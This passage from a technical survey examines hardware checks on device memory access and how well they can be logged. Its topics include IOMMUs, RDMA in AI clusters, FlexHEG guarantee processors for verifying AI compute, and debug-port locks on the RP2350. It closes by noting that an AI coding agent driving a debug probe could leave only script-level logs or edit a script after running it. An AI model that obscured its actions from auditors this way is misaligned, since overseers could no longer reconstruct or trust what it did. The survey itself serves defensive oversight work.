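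Bounce buffers have another use in *confidential virtual machines*, whose memory is encrypted so that neither the hypervisor nor devices can read it. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes the usual workaround, in which the guest's kernel encrypts outgoing data and copies it to an unencrypted shared buffer, where the hypervisor or the device reads it. The guest copies incoming data from the buffer and decrypts it.

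### What the protection costs

Rajapaksha and colleagues measured the cost between two servers with a 200 Gb/s link and 16 parallel streams of traffic. Tătulea (2026), in *swiotlb Under Pressure*, measured bounce buffers in confidential virtual machines, with 16 streams of mostly outgoing traffic. (The title refers to the part of Linux that manages bounce buffers.)

| Protection | Throughput | Measured by |
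|---|---|---|
| No IOMMU | 197.9 Gb/s | Rajapaksha and colleagues |
| Deferred invalidation | 197.7 Gb/s | Rajapaksha and colleagues |
| Strict invalidation | 140.4 Gb/s | Rajapaksha and colleagues |
| Strict, with bounce buffers | About 132 Gb/s | Rajapaksha and colleagues |
| Linux's general bounce buffers, confidential VM | 30% of the rate without them | Tătulea |
| Buffers set aside in advance by the driver, same test | 80–90% of that rate | Tătulea |

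Deferred invalidation barely slows transfers, which is why Linux uses it. Strict invalidation reduces the transfer rate by 29% compared with deferred invalidation, mostly because the processor has to wait for the IOMMU. One request to discard a translation took an average of 2,548 processor cycles on an Intel server and 6,968 on an AMD one, or about 1.1 and 2.5 µs. By comparison, a full-size packet arrives every 62 ns at 200 Gb/s.

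The figures for bounce buffers are harder to reconcile. Rajapaksha and colleagues lost only about another 6% when they added them to strict invalidation, but Tătulea lost 70%. Their set-ups differ a good deal. According to Tătulea, copying often adds less overhead than finding and managing buffers when many queues compete for a limited pool. The driver's own buffers avoid most of that management overhead, so the 70% loss seems to come largely from the current design of Linux's pool.

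Researchers have been trying to reduce the overhead of strict protection for about a decade. In 2016, *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* proposed copying everything through permanently mapped buffers, and reported up to five times the throughput of the safest earlier method on a 40 Gb/s card. In *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) claim to have removed nearly all the overhead of the strictest protection without new hardware. According to xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, the page that accompanies their code, the modified kernel gives each list of buffers a continuous run of addresses, unmaps buffers in batches and keeps cached parts of the page table that are still valid. Their code is a patch for one Linux version, 6.0.3, so an administrator can't simply switch it on.

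Strict invalidation is only one source of overhead. Speakers at Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, measured losses of up to 20% at 200 Gb/s when a card used more pages than the IOMMU's cache could hold.

This overhead matters little on a machine that controls motors. At one command per millisecond, even the AMD server's average of 2.5 µs takes only 0.25% of one core's time, and the slowest request in that test took 14 µs, 1.4% of the interval between commands. Deferred invalidation saves such a machine almost no time and leaves it exposed for longer than a busy server would be. On Linux, the boot option `iommu.strict=1` selects strict mode.

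### Where Windows, macOS and Linux stand

Kernel DMA Protection on Windows is no longer limited to Thunderbolt. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* states that it covers the boot process and, while Windows runs, devices on easily accessible ports, including internal M.2 slots. Manufacturers must put every DMA-capable device behind an IOMMU that is on by default.

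The protection still depends on the device's driver. Drivers have to opt in to DMA remapping, Microsoft's name for translating a device's addresses through the IOMMU. Microsoft's *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers* recommends that they opt in device by device. By default, according to Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection for Thunderbolt*, Windows blocks a device with an incompatible driver if somebody plugs it in before a user has logged in or while the screen is locked. The device starts once the user unlocks the machine, and it keeps working when the screen locks again. This stops a stranger who has a few minutes alone with the machine, but it doesn't help much if the owner plugs in a malicious dock.

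Administrators can set a stricter policy that always blocks incompatible external devices. The United States Department of Defense requires this policy in its Windows 11 configuration guide (STIG-A-View, *WN11-EP-000310*), and the requirement is still in the February 2026 edition (STIG Viewer, *V-253426*, 2026).

macOS has had the IOMMU on by default since 2012. The weakness that Markettos and colleagues found there was that all devices shared one page table, and the 10.12.4 update did not change that. Their Macs had Intel processors, however, and Apple has since moved to its own chips, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to a new Mac.

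Linux now treats Thunderbolt devices as less trusted than internal ones. On Intel and AMD machines, it still uses deferred invalidation for internal cards unless an administrator changes the setting. Markettos and colleagues found that the distributions they tested left the IOMMU off by default, and the firmware on many machines also disabled it. Anyone responsible for a particular Linux machine has to check its settings, because the kernel version alone doesn't determine how the IOMMU is configured.

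### Protection that was reported but absent

Even those settings may be wrong. In December 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which collects and publishes reports of security flaws, described a fault in some PC motherboards' UEFI firmware, the software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. The firmware indicated that DMA protection was active but had failed to initialise the IOMMU (*Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards*, 2025). Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the game company Riot Games found the fault.

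An attacker needs physical access and a DMA-capable PCIe device to exploit the fault, and the device has to act during boot, before the operating system sets up its own defences. GIGABYTE rates the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. This period is short, but a device that alters the operating system as it loads can affect every log that system writes afterwards. This kind of risk is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access checks to cover start-up.

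The note lists 24 vendors. Some boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI have the fault, six other vendors are recorded as saying they are unaffected, and the status of the remaining 14 was unknown when CERT last revised the note on 22 December. A firmware update is the remedy, but on affected ASUS boards, which span 13 Intel chipset series, the owner must also set IOMMU DMA Protection to "Enable with Full Protection" in the firmware settings.

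Routine checks would probably have missed this fault. Microsoft's *Direct Memory Access (DMA) protection on Surface devices* tells owners that protection is active if Kernel DMA Protection is listed as "Enabled" in the System Information window. The Defense Department's guide has auditors check the Windows registry value that sets the policy for incompatible devices, but that value can be correct even when the IOMMU is doing nothing. Both checks rely on reported information rather than a test of the IOMMU itself, and the firmware on the affected boards reported the IOMMU's state incorrectly.

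Testing the IOMMU itself requires connecting a device that requests a page it has no permission to access, and confirming that the request fails. The test should run once during early boot and again under the loaded operating system, because different software configures the IOMMU at each stage. It should also confirm that the fault appears in a log that someone reads. Markettos and colleagues published their platform partly so that vendors could run audits like this. Few owners of a single PC will do so, but a company that builds a hundred identical robot controllers can test one and repeat the test whenever the firmware changes.

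## Accelerators that drive the network card in AI clusters

In an AI cluster, an *accelerator*, a chip such as a GPU that does an AI model's calculations, can command a network card without involving any program on the server's processor. The IOMMU may not check the traffic between the two devices either, because vendors advise operators to turn off the setting that routes that traffic through the IOMMU.

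Large AI models need many accelerators, often in different servers, that constantly exchange data. The network cards move this data by *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which one server's card writes data into another server's memory without involving the second server's processor. NVIDIA, which makes both accelerators and network cards, publishes two libraries for this, NCCL and NVSHMEM.

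### Three ways to send the same data

Suppose an accelerator has finished a calculation and another server needs the result. In the oldest arrangement, *host staging*, the processor sends it on the accelerator's behalf:

1. The processor waits for the accelerator to finish, then has the result copied to a buffer in the server's main memory.
2. It writes a work request for the network card, with the buffer's address, the length and the destination.
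3. It rings the card's doorbell.
4. The card reads the request and the buffer by DMA and sends the data.

*GPUDirect RDMA*, which NVIDIA introduced in 2013, removes the copy in main memory. It gives the accelerator's memory addresses on PCIe, so the network card can read that memory directly. The processor still issues the commands. In its post on NVSHMEM, NVIDIA describes how a *proxy thread*, a thread on the processor that passes on requests, does this:

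1. The accelerator leaves the data in its own memory and writes a short request to a buffer in main memory.
2. The proxy thread, which checks that buffer continuously, finds the request and writes a work request for the card.
3. The proxy thread rings the doorbell.
4. The card reads the work request from main memory and the data from the accelerator's memory, and sends the data.
5. The card reports completion to the proxy thread, which notifies the accelerator.

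*Device-initiated networking* removes the proxy thread too. NVSHMEM has offered it since version 2.6, and NCCL since version 2.28, as Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, describe:

1. Code on the accelerator writes the work request to a queue in the accelerator's own memory.
2. The same code rings the card's doorbell, which software on the host mapped into the accelerator's address space during set-up.
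3. The card reads the request and the data from the accelerator's memory and sends the data.
4. The card writes a completion notice where the accelerator can read it.

NVIDIA also developed two intermediate forms. GPUDirect Async, from 2016, let the accelerator ring the doorbell, but only for requests the processor had prepared. NVSHMEM 3.0.6 added a mode in which the processor handles the doorbell, for machines without the driver setting that device-initiated networking otherwise needs.

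### What the host can log

| Arrangement | What the host's software can log for each transfer |
|---|---|
| Host staging | Destination, size, time and the data itself |
| GPUDirect RDMA with a proxy thread | Destination, size, time and memory addresses, but not the data |
| GPUDirect Async (2016) | The prepared request, but not when the accelerator triggers it |
| Device-initiated, processor handles the doorbell | The time of the doorbell write |
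| Device-initiated | Nothing |

The proxy thread is a convenient place to log requests because every request passes through it in a standard form. In NCCL, each request is a 64-byte record containing the source, the destination, the size and sometimes a small value to send. Hamidouche and colleagues list "host-side inspection and tracing" as an advantage of the proxy and "device-side tools only" for the direct route. Device-side tools run on the accelerator, so an auditor who relies on them has to trust the accelerator's software.

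The host can still log the set-up of device-initiated networking. In NCCL, every participant registers an area of memory and receives keys to the other participants' areas. A log of these registrations shows which accelerators could write to which memory, but not whether they did. A system-call audit produces the same kind of record when a DPDK program maps a network card's registers.

### What the operators gain

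Host staging uses a lot of memory bandwidth. The servers that Hamidouche and colleagues tested have eight accelerators and eight 400 Gb/s ports for traffic between them. A port at full rate sends 50 GB/s, and each staged byte enters main memory once and leaves it once:

- data sent: 8 × 50 GB/s = 400 GB/s
- main memory traffic: 2 × 400 GB/s = 800 GB/s

The main memory of such a two-processor server can carry roughly 600 GB/s at best, so staging data there could not keep the ports full even if the processors did nothing else. GPUDirect RDMA removes that load from main memory.

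Device-initiated networking addresses a different limit, the number of requests a proxy thread can handle. NVIDIA compared it with the proxy method in NVSHMEM on four servers with 200 Gb/s cards, after turning off NVLink, the direct connection between accelerators. Hamidouche and colleagues measured round trips between two newer accelerators.

| Test | Proxy thread | Device-initiated | Measured by |
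|---|---|---|---|
| 8-byte writes per second | 1.7 million | Up to 180 million | NVIDIA |
| Smallest message that fills the link | 16 KiB | 2 KiB | NVIDIA |
| Exchange among 32 accelerators, messages under 8 KiB | 128–256 µs | About 64 µs | NVIDIA |
| Round trip in NCCL, 4–128 bytes | 18.0 µs | 16.7 µs | Hamidouche and colleagues |
| Round trip in NVSHMEM, 4–128 bytes | 16.0 µs | 24.3 µs | Hamidouche and colleagues |

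For a single small message, the direct route is 1.3 µs faster than the proxy thread in NCCL but 8.3 µs slower in NVSHMEM, so latency alone would hardly justify it. With large messages, the two methods perform alike. The direct route helps when sending very many small messages at once, because the accelerator can issue about a hundred times as many requests as the proxy thread. Adding more proxy threads did not help much in NVIDIA's tests.

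*Mixture-of-experts* models produce this kind of traffic. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts may be on different accelerators, and the model decides where each piece goes during the calculation, so the processor cannot prepare the requests in advance. In the low-latency tests by Hamidouche and colleagues, each message to an expert was 14,352 bytes and each message returning a result was 14,336 bytes. A 400 Gb/s port can send about 3.5 million messages of either size a second. A proxy thread that handles 1.7 million messages a second would fill only about half of the link, although a newer processor might do better than the one NVIDIA tested. *NCCL EP* (2026), a library for this traffic, builds on NCCL's device-initiated functions.

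Many machines still use the proxy. It remains NVSHMEM's default for traffic between servers, according to NVIDIA's *NVSHMEM Performance*. Amazon's cloud servers with GPUs support only the proxy for NVSHMEM, according to a practitioner's notes in pythonsheets' *NVSHMEM Multi-NIC Support with AWS EFA* (2026). NCCL uses the direct route if the hardware supports it and otherwise falls back to the proxy. An operator who wants a host log can select the proxy with an environment variable, but the person who runs the job can usually change that variable. The operator therefore also needs to confirm which route each job used.

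### Records on the card and in the network

All three arrangements end at the network card, so a log on the card covers them all. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that modern cards are programmable, handle up to 800 Gb/s and can read the accelerator's memory by DMA. The log can therefore include the work request as well as the packets it produced. The card's internal software then becomes part of the log's trusted computing base.

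A *data processing unit* (DPU) is a network card with its own general-purpose processor cores, which can run an operating system separate from the server's. If the cluster's operator manages the DPU and the customer manages the server, the customer's administrators cannot easily alter the DPU's log. Cloud companies already divide control in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's Nitro system, which uses network cards as a hardware boundary between virtual machines.

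Switches can log traffic from outside the server. A switch can count what a card sends even if somebody has tampered with the card's software, and an auditor can compare that count with the card's own record. But the switch cannot read the accelerator's memory directly, and if the cards encrypt their traffic, it can record little more than the endpoints, sizes and times.

None of these log points covers NVLink. In the servers that Hamidouche and colleagues tested, NVLink carries 900 GB/s per accelerator, counting both directions, and the mixture-of-experts software uses it in preference to the network whenever it connects two accelerators. NCCL's newest functions let an accelerator reach another's memory over NVLink with ordinary loads and stores. An auditor can ignore this traffic when checking what left a server, but not when checking what the accelerators computed together.

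Storage is a separate problem. For one 400 Gb/s port at full rate, with packets that each carry 4,096 bytes of data and ignoring their headers:

- data: 50 GB/s × 86,400 s = 4.32 PB a day
- packets: 4.32 PB / 4,096 bytes = about 1.05 trillion a day
- log, at 64 bytes a packet: 67.5 TB a day

A server with eight such ports would produce 540 TB of records a day, and the 576 servers in the cluster that Hamidouche and colleagues used would produce 311 PB a day. No operator will keep a full copy of the traffic, and few would keep even these records for long.

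Logging every work request takes less space when the requests are large. At full rate, 14,352-byte messages need about 19 TB of records a day for each port, while 1 MB transfers need about 0.28 TB. With NVIDIA's 8-byte writes, the log would be eight times the size of the data. Recording only totals takes far less space. If a card records one 64-byte total per second for each of 1,000 destinations, the log grows by about 5.5 GB a day. These totals would show that an accelerator sent 3 TB to an unexpected server, but not what the data was or which request sent it. A sensible system would keep totals for everything and detailed records for a sample, or for destinations outside the job.

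### Sending device traffic through the IOMMU

The server can also check data passing between an accelerator and a network card. The two often connect to the same PCIe switch, which can pass data directly from one to the other. This direct traffic bypasses the IOMMU, which sits above the switch, near the processor. *Access Control Services* (ACS) is a set of PCIe functions that can make the switch send device-to-device traffic up to the IOMMU instead. The IOMMU then translates and checks each address before the data travels back down to its destination.

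ACS thus lets the IOMMU block writes to the wrong memory, but the IOMMU keeps no log of the transfers it allows. Routing transfers through the IOMMU also adds delay and uses bandwidth near the processor that the direct path leaves free.

For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* tells operators to disable ACS if it is enabled on the PCIe switches. It warns that routing the traffic through the processor can cause "a significant performance reduction or even a hang", but gives no figures. As early as 2015, the server maker Supermicro told owners of NVIDIA's K80 accelerator to turn ACS off to get proper bandwidth, and warned that the operating system might turn it on again.

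On some servers, NVIDIA suggests following this advice by disabling I/O virtualisation in the firmware, which turns off the IOMMU for every device in the machine. With certain PCIe switches, the operator can disable ACS alone from the operating system and leave the IOMMU on for other traffic. An auditor should prefer this narrower method, but the operator has to repeat it after every restart, so a single inspection doesn't establish how the server will be set later.

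NVIDIA says virtual machines require ACS because the server must keep one customer's devices away from another's memory. For maximum speed in virtual machines, it advises turning on *Address Translation Services* (ATS) in the network card. With this optional feature, mentioned in connection with the Thunderclap study, the card requests a translation from the IOMMU, stores it, and marks later requests as already translated. NVIDIA's settings for virtualisation hosts redirect requests through the IOMMU but let translated ones go directly between devices. The IOMMU then determines which memory the card may use but does not check each transfer, so the card must be trusted to use only the translations it received.

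The advice to disable ACS is reasonable for a cluster with a single owner and no outside users. The owner trusts the accelerators and the network cards about equally, so a check between them would mostly catch faults. The missing check matters more if someone outside the company has to vouch for what the accelerators did, because a faulty or altered card could change an accelerator's memory without leaving a trace on the host.

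### What link encryption and TDISP check

Many PCIe connections carry data unencrypted, so a component between a device and the processor could read or change it. PCIe *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE) encrypts the data and lets the receiver detect changes. A related standard, the *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP), defines how a confidential virtual machine decides whether to trust a device. Without TDISP, the virtual machine exchanges data with devices through bounce buffers in unencrypted memory.

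AMD (2023) describes how its processors are designed to use both standards:

1. A security processor in the server establishes an authenticated channel to the device and sets up the link's encryption keys.
2. The host's software assigns the device to a virtual machine, and the device locks the settings that affect security.
3. The virtual machine checks the device's certificate, measurements of its firmware, and a report of where its registers appear in memory.
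4. If the virtual machine accepts these, the security processor lets the device start, and the IOMMU allows it to use the machine's private memory.

If someone changes a locked setting afterwards, the device goes into an error state. These steps give good evidence of which device is present, which firmware it loaded and where its registers are, but they do not check the device's later commands. An accelerator with an approved certificate and approved firmware can ring a network card's doorbell a million times a second and send any data its software supplies. The firmware may also contain errors, since a measurement shows only that it matches a known version.

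The standards make logging harder. AMD lists as one advantage that the host's software can observe less of the traffic between a device and a virtual machine. A cloud company's hypervisor therefore loses a place to log this traffic, and a monitor on the encrypted part of the link records ciphertext instead of addresses and values. This gives the customer more privacy, but anyone who must check how the customer uses the accelerators needs a log inside the virtual machine or on the devices.

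The encryption standard also has flaws. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) reports three that could let an attacker with physical or low-level access make a receiver accept outdated or incorrect data, which operating systems may not detect. AMD and Intel products are affected. NVIDIA and three other vendors said theirs are not, and the status of the other 19 vendors listed was unknown in December 2025. The body that maintains PCIe has drafted a correction, which manufacturers have to deliver through firmware or new hardware.

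According to a merge message in the Linux kernel source, the merge adds support for device authentication and link encryption, and the full TDISP procedure is the next phase of work.

### A separate processor that governs the accelerator

A network card's log records what happened, but some people want accelerators that block certain work. The researcher David Dalrymple developed the original concept for such a system, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG). It is mainly meant to let rival states check each other's AI development without an inspector both trust. In the design described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a small *guarantee processor* sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, and can access the data and instructions that pass between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and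 erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The enclosure could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

According to the proposal, the guarantee processor could sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than a given amount of computation" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run above a set size unless the owner has a valid licence, or by blocking the accelerator if the owner hasn't installed a required update within three months. The parties would agree in advance on who may change these rules, such as the chip's owner alone or a group of states.

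This design resembles Anderson's 1972 reference monitor. The processor sits on the data path, which is meant to ensure that the check always runs. The enclosure protects the processor from tampering, and outsiders should be able to verify it because its design is small and open-source. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into a replacement network card, because operators can already swap these cards and traffic between servers has to pass through them. To cover work that stays inside one server, the card would also have to read the accelerator's memory.

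A cheaper alternative is to run software in a protected part of the processor that signs a record of each training run, but Petrie and Aarne note that this doesn't stop a developer from running other software without such records. Cryptographic proofs of a computation need no special hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, which argues for FlexHEG, says they currently require far too much computation to be used for AI.

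#### How far it has got

FlexHEG is at an early prototype stage. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay, its developers demonstrated a prototype in November 2024, and FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders that month. The essay adds that FlexHEG is not ready for use and that no projects are active. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. These measurements can help identify the kind of work the accelerator is doing, but the prototype is far from being able to control the accelerator's data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the modules as conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler licensing mechanisms at the same time.

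The schedule is hard to meet. Petrie and Aarne want a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that adding the hardware to leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work, so if work started in October 2026, older chips would stop mattering in mid-2030 at the earliest. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but those parts would be easier to separate from the accelerator.

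#### Bandwidth, encryption and tampering

Petrie and Aarne argue that a small guarantee processor can handle this much data by checking a sample. They note that network cards already process 100 GB/s and can encrypt the data as it passes. They suggest making the guarantee processor fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell accelerator. If 1% of the computations differ from what the developer claims, 500 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This holds only if the developer can't predict which computations will be checked and can't give the processor false data.

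NVLink is harder to handle this way because it carries 450 GB/s in each direction, 4.5 times as much as the fastest of those cards. Petrie and colleagues allow for several accelerators in one enclosure with a single guarantee processor, which would avoid the problem by keeping the links between them inside. But a failed part would be harder to replace, and the processor would still need another way to track what the accelerators exchange.

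Encrypted traffic is a second difficulty, since a card that receives only ciphertext cannot identify a training run. Under the proposal, the guarantee processor encrypts the data itself as it leaves the enclosure, so it has access to the unencrypted version. That works for encryption on the link, but software on the accelerator can also scramble data before sending it, and then the guarantee processor has to examine the accelerator's memory or instructions. A retrofitted card may not be able to do this, because as of April 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked memory access by other companies' devices. Petrie and Aarne expect that NVIDIA may have to change this restriction anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

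The most serious doubts concern physical tampering, because the owner of the accelerators may have a reason to open them. A talk on FlexHEG at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, warned that protective enclosures have limits against someone with unlimited time to study and modify the hardware. Petrie and Aarne don't dispute this. They count four products with the highest rating in a United States standard for tamper resistance, and know of no public break of any of them. But attackers broke an older IBM device of this kind, and it is unclear whether the current ones would withstand a state. Those products also give off much less heat than an AI accelerator, whose enclosure would have to release the extra heat without giving attackers an opening.

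Their reply depends on what the enclosure is for. An enclosure used to verify past work only has to show that somebody opened it. A cheat would have to open a large share of a data centre's accelerators without leaving marks, and inspectors could add seals and cameras, as they do for nuclear material. An enclosure used to enforce a rule in future has to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past the guarantee processor. That is much harder, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

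## Debug ports and the RP2350 microcontroller

Most microcontrollers have a debug port. Through it, someone holding the circuit board may be able to control the chip without opening a sealed enclosure or changing any software. Developers use the port, and factories use it to test boards on the production line.

*JTAG* and *Serial Wire Debug* (SWD) are two common kinds of debug port. JTAG is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which developed it for testing circuit boards, and needs at least four signal wires. SWD does a similar job with two wires and is used on chips with Arm-designed processors. With both, a small adapter called a *debug probe* connects the wires to a PC, usually over USB.

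### From the PC to the register

Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022) defines the debug access port as a block that makes requests on a chip's system bus and gives an external debugger access to that bus. The port is therefore a bus master. A write takes four steps:

1. A developer enters an address and a value in debug software on the PC.
2. The software passes them to the probe, which sends them down the wires bit by bit.
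3. The debug access port puts the address and the value on the chip's internal bus.
4. The bus delivers the value to the register, and the device acts on it.

The chip's program runs no instruction in any of these steps, so it logs none of them. In the servo example, the application's last record would still show 90 degrees after a tool had turned the camera.

Iosoft's *PicoReg 2* describes a free Python program for "non-invasive debugging" of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, over SWD. The program uses the manufacturer's list of register names and addresses. Reading a register can still affect the software running on a chip. On many chips, for example, reading a serial port's data register removes the byte from the queue, which can change what the software receives next.

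Some debug connections need no cable. Arm's definition includes one core debugging another on the same chip, which software can do without anyone touching the board. A register monitor such as M2MON can prevent this by blocking access to the debug units. On some servers, the management processor can operate a debug port, so someone can use it remotely.

### Fuses and life-cycle states

An open debug port is a serious weakness in a product that strangers can pick up. One risk Arm lists is that an attacker could use a compromised device to attack other systems connected to it. Chip makers therefore provide ways to lock the port.

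The simplest lock on a debug port is a *fuse*, a bit in one-time memory that is supposed to be permanent once set. The manufacturer loads and tests the product, then sets the fuse that disables debugging. This leaves no key to steal, but the manufacturer also loses debug access.

Other chips tie debug access to a *life-cycle state*, which they also keep in one-time memory. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the factory stages for an open-source security chip. A new chip starts in a raw state and can do nothing until a secret token moves it to a test state. In the test state the processor runs and debugging works. The factory can then put the chip in a locked state to protect it in transit, and another token unlocks it for further testing.

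The later stages are clearer in Caliptra, an open-source security block for larger chips. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a finished chip enters a production state, in which debugging requires a valid signature. The manufacturer can define up to eight debug levels with different privileges. A chip returned for analysis is at the end of its working life and no longer part of the active fleet. A chip can also move from any other state to a scrap state, which erases the secrets in its fuses. This move requires no token, so destroying the secrets is deliberately easier than accessing them.

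### Unlocking a port with Arm's scheme

*Authenticated debug* lets a manufacturer close the port and still get back in. The chip issues a challenge and opens the port only for a correctly signed reply. Arm's version, ADAC, is part of the documentation of Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)*, an open-source firmware project for small Arm processors. The exchange works as follows:

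1. The chip starts locked. The tool can reach only a mailbox, which remains available for messages when the rest of the port is closed.
2. Software on the PC asks the chip's *authenticator* for access. The authenticator is trusted code that may run from permanent memory, from the boot software or as a service after the chip has started.
3. The authenticator sends a challenge, preferably a random number. A reply recorded in an earlier session will not match it.
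4. The PC obtains a signed token that answers the challenge and lists the requested permissions. The signing key can be on the PC or on a remote server.
5. The authenticator verifies the signature. It then checks the chain of certificates that links the signing key to a root key, which the manufacturer has registered in the chip in advance.
6. It checks the limits in those certificates. A certificate may be valid only for one chip, one family of chips or one life-cycle state.
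7. It calculates which permissions to grant and opens those parts of the chip.
8. A *cold reset*, which happens when the power is turned off and on, should lock the chip again. A *warm reset*, which restarts it without cutting the power, can leave the port unlocked.

For step 7, Arm gives each permission one bit, with 1 for allowed and 0 for refused. The chip combines four sets of bits:

granted = (requested AND certificates AND adjustable) OR (preset AND NOT adjustable)

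"Certificates" means the permissions that every certificate in the chain allows. "Adjustable" marks the permissions that an unlock can change on this chip. All others keep their preset value. In this example, every preset value is 0, and the four permissions are invented because Arm lets the chip's designer decide what each bit means.

| | Debug the main program | Debug the secure program | Use the bus directly | Use the device's keys |
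|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certificates allow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjustable on this chip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Granted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A technician who is allowed to debug only the main program could still move a motor. A debugging tool that controls a core can make it execute a store, so if the main program can write to the timer that controls the motor, the tool can too. To protect the motor during maintenance, a designer has to block the timer's registers separately or disconnect the motor.

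Arm's ADAC specification doesn't cover the security of the debug link, so ADAC by itself doesn't tie the open port to the tool that unlocked it. If a technician unplugs the probe and leaves the device on, the next person to connect one may find the port still open.

### Whether an unlock leaves a record

Arm's description of the architecture and its security model does not require the chip to record that its debug port was unlocked. Unless the designer adds a log, there may be no evidence after the next cold reset that the port was open.

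The signer may have a record, though. In one of Arm's examples, a technician connects diagnostic equipment to a device and a cloud service generates the token. If the service logs every token and the chip always issues a fresh challenge, the log has an entry for each unlock, with the permissions requested. In another example, a developer signs with a local key, so any record of the signing would be on the developer's own computer.

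Signing logs are less complete on a chip that reuses challenges. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes a similar exchange on the company's chips, in which the challenge stays the same until someone updates it. One signed token should therefore open the port repeatedly but leave only one entry in the signer's log. A company that holds an access certificate can also create as many tokens as it needs without contacting the certificate's issuer, so the issuer knows only who could have opened the devices.

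None of these records would show what the tool wrote once the port was open. A chip could at least record each unlock, if its authenticator made the record before opening the port. The record would have to be stored where the tool can't alter it afterwards, such as in one-time programmable memory. Sixty-four spare fuses could count 64 unlocks, which is plenty for a device that a technician services once a year.

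### Raspberry Pi's public test

The RP2350 went on sale in August 2024 and costs $1.10 for a single unit. It can block unsigned software, and its owner can permanently disable debugging. Raspberry Pi thinks most chip companies keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, and it chose instead to pay people to look for weaknesses in its own.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) sets out the rules of a contest in which entrants had to get past the signature check on the A2 revision, then on sale, run unsigned code and use it to read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Three judges would assess the entries, and an independent member of the panel had the deciding vote if they disagreed. The contest opened on 8 August 2024 with a $10,000 prize and was meant to last a month. Nobody had won by then, so the company doubled the prize and moved the deadline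 to 31 December.

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid contest entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. The contest offered a single $20,000 prize, but the company paid that amount to each of the four winners. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to examine the chip, found a fifth weakness outside the contest. The findings showed that permanent settings, including the one that disables debugging, protect a chip only if its circuits still read and enforce them correctly when a skilled person tampers with it.

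Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both how well its tamper detection worked and how much an attack would cost. For two of the five weaknesses, owners of A2 chips had no remedy except a new revision. For the other three, the company suggested protective settings or ways of storing secrets, but one of these measures involved turning off firmware updates over USB, a maintenance route.

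The corrected chip came out at the end of July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains how the revisions differ:

| Revision | What became of it | The five weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Production stopped; unsold chips withdrawn from distributors | All present |
| A3 | An intermediate version; about 30,000 chips set aside for the company's own boards | Some fixed |
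| A4 | Replaced A2 | Four fixed; one could still expose stored secrets, at significant expense |

The company had no plans for an A5 revision. By then it had sold more than half a million boards with the chip, and other firms had built the chip into their own products. A software update cannot turn an A2 into an A4, so an auditor has to check the revision code printed on the chip.

Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 challenge alongside the A4. The new challenge tests the encryption that protects the chip's software, but not the debug lock. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) announced in January that nobody had won. The company then removed one of the defences to make the task easier, and the deadline is now 31 October 2026.

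In September 2026, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reported that a separate laboratory, the security team at cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, had regained debug access to the secure part of a locked RP2350. The article does not give the chip's revision, so it is unclear whether the A4 is vulnerable. The work required specialised equipment and direct access to the silicon, so the lock still keeps out someone with only a probe and a few minutes.

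Even a lock that works perfectly may leave some registers exposed, because it covers only those its designers list. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had bypassed a memory protection in iPhones through undocumented Apple registers, possibly meant for debugging.

### AI coding agents and the debug probe

Debug software runs on an ordinary PC, and much of it works from the command line or from scripts. An AI coding agent that can run programs on that PC can operate a connected probe, unless somebody has blocked its access. This helps development because the agent can load a program onto the chip, read the registers, find a fault and try again without waiting for a person.

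Any record of such a session will be on the PC, and its detail depends on how the agent uses the probe. If the agent calls a tool that takes one address and one value at a time, an ordinary tool-call log contains every write. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the log may contain only a command such as `python test_servo.py`. The script could make thousands of writes, or change a value in response to something it read, so an auditor would need both the script and its output to work out what happened. The agent might also edit the script after running it, before anyone looks at it.

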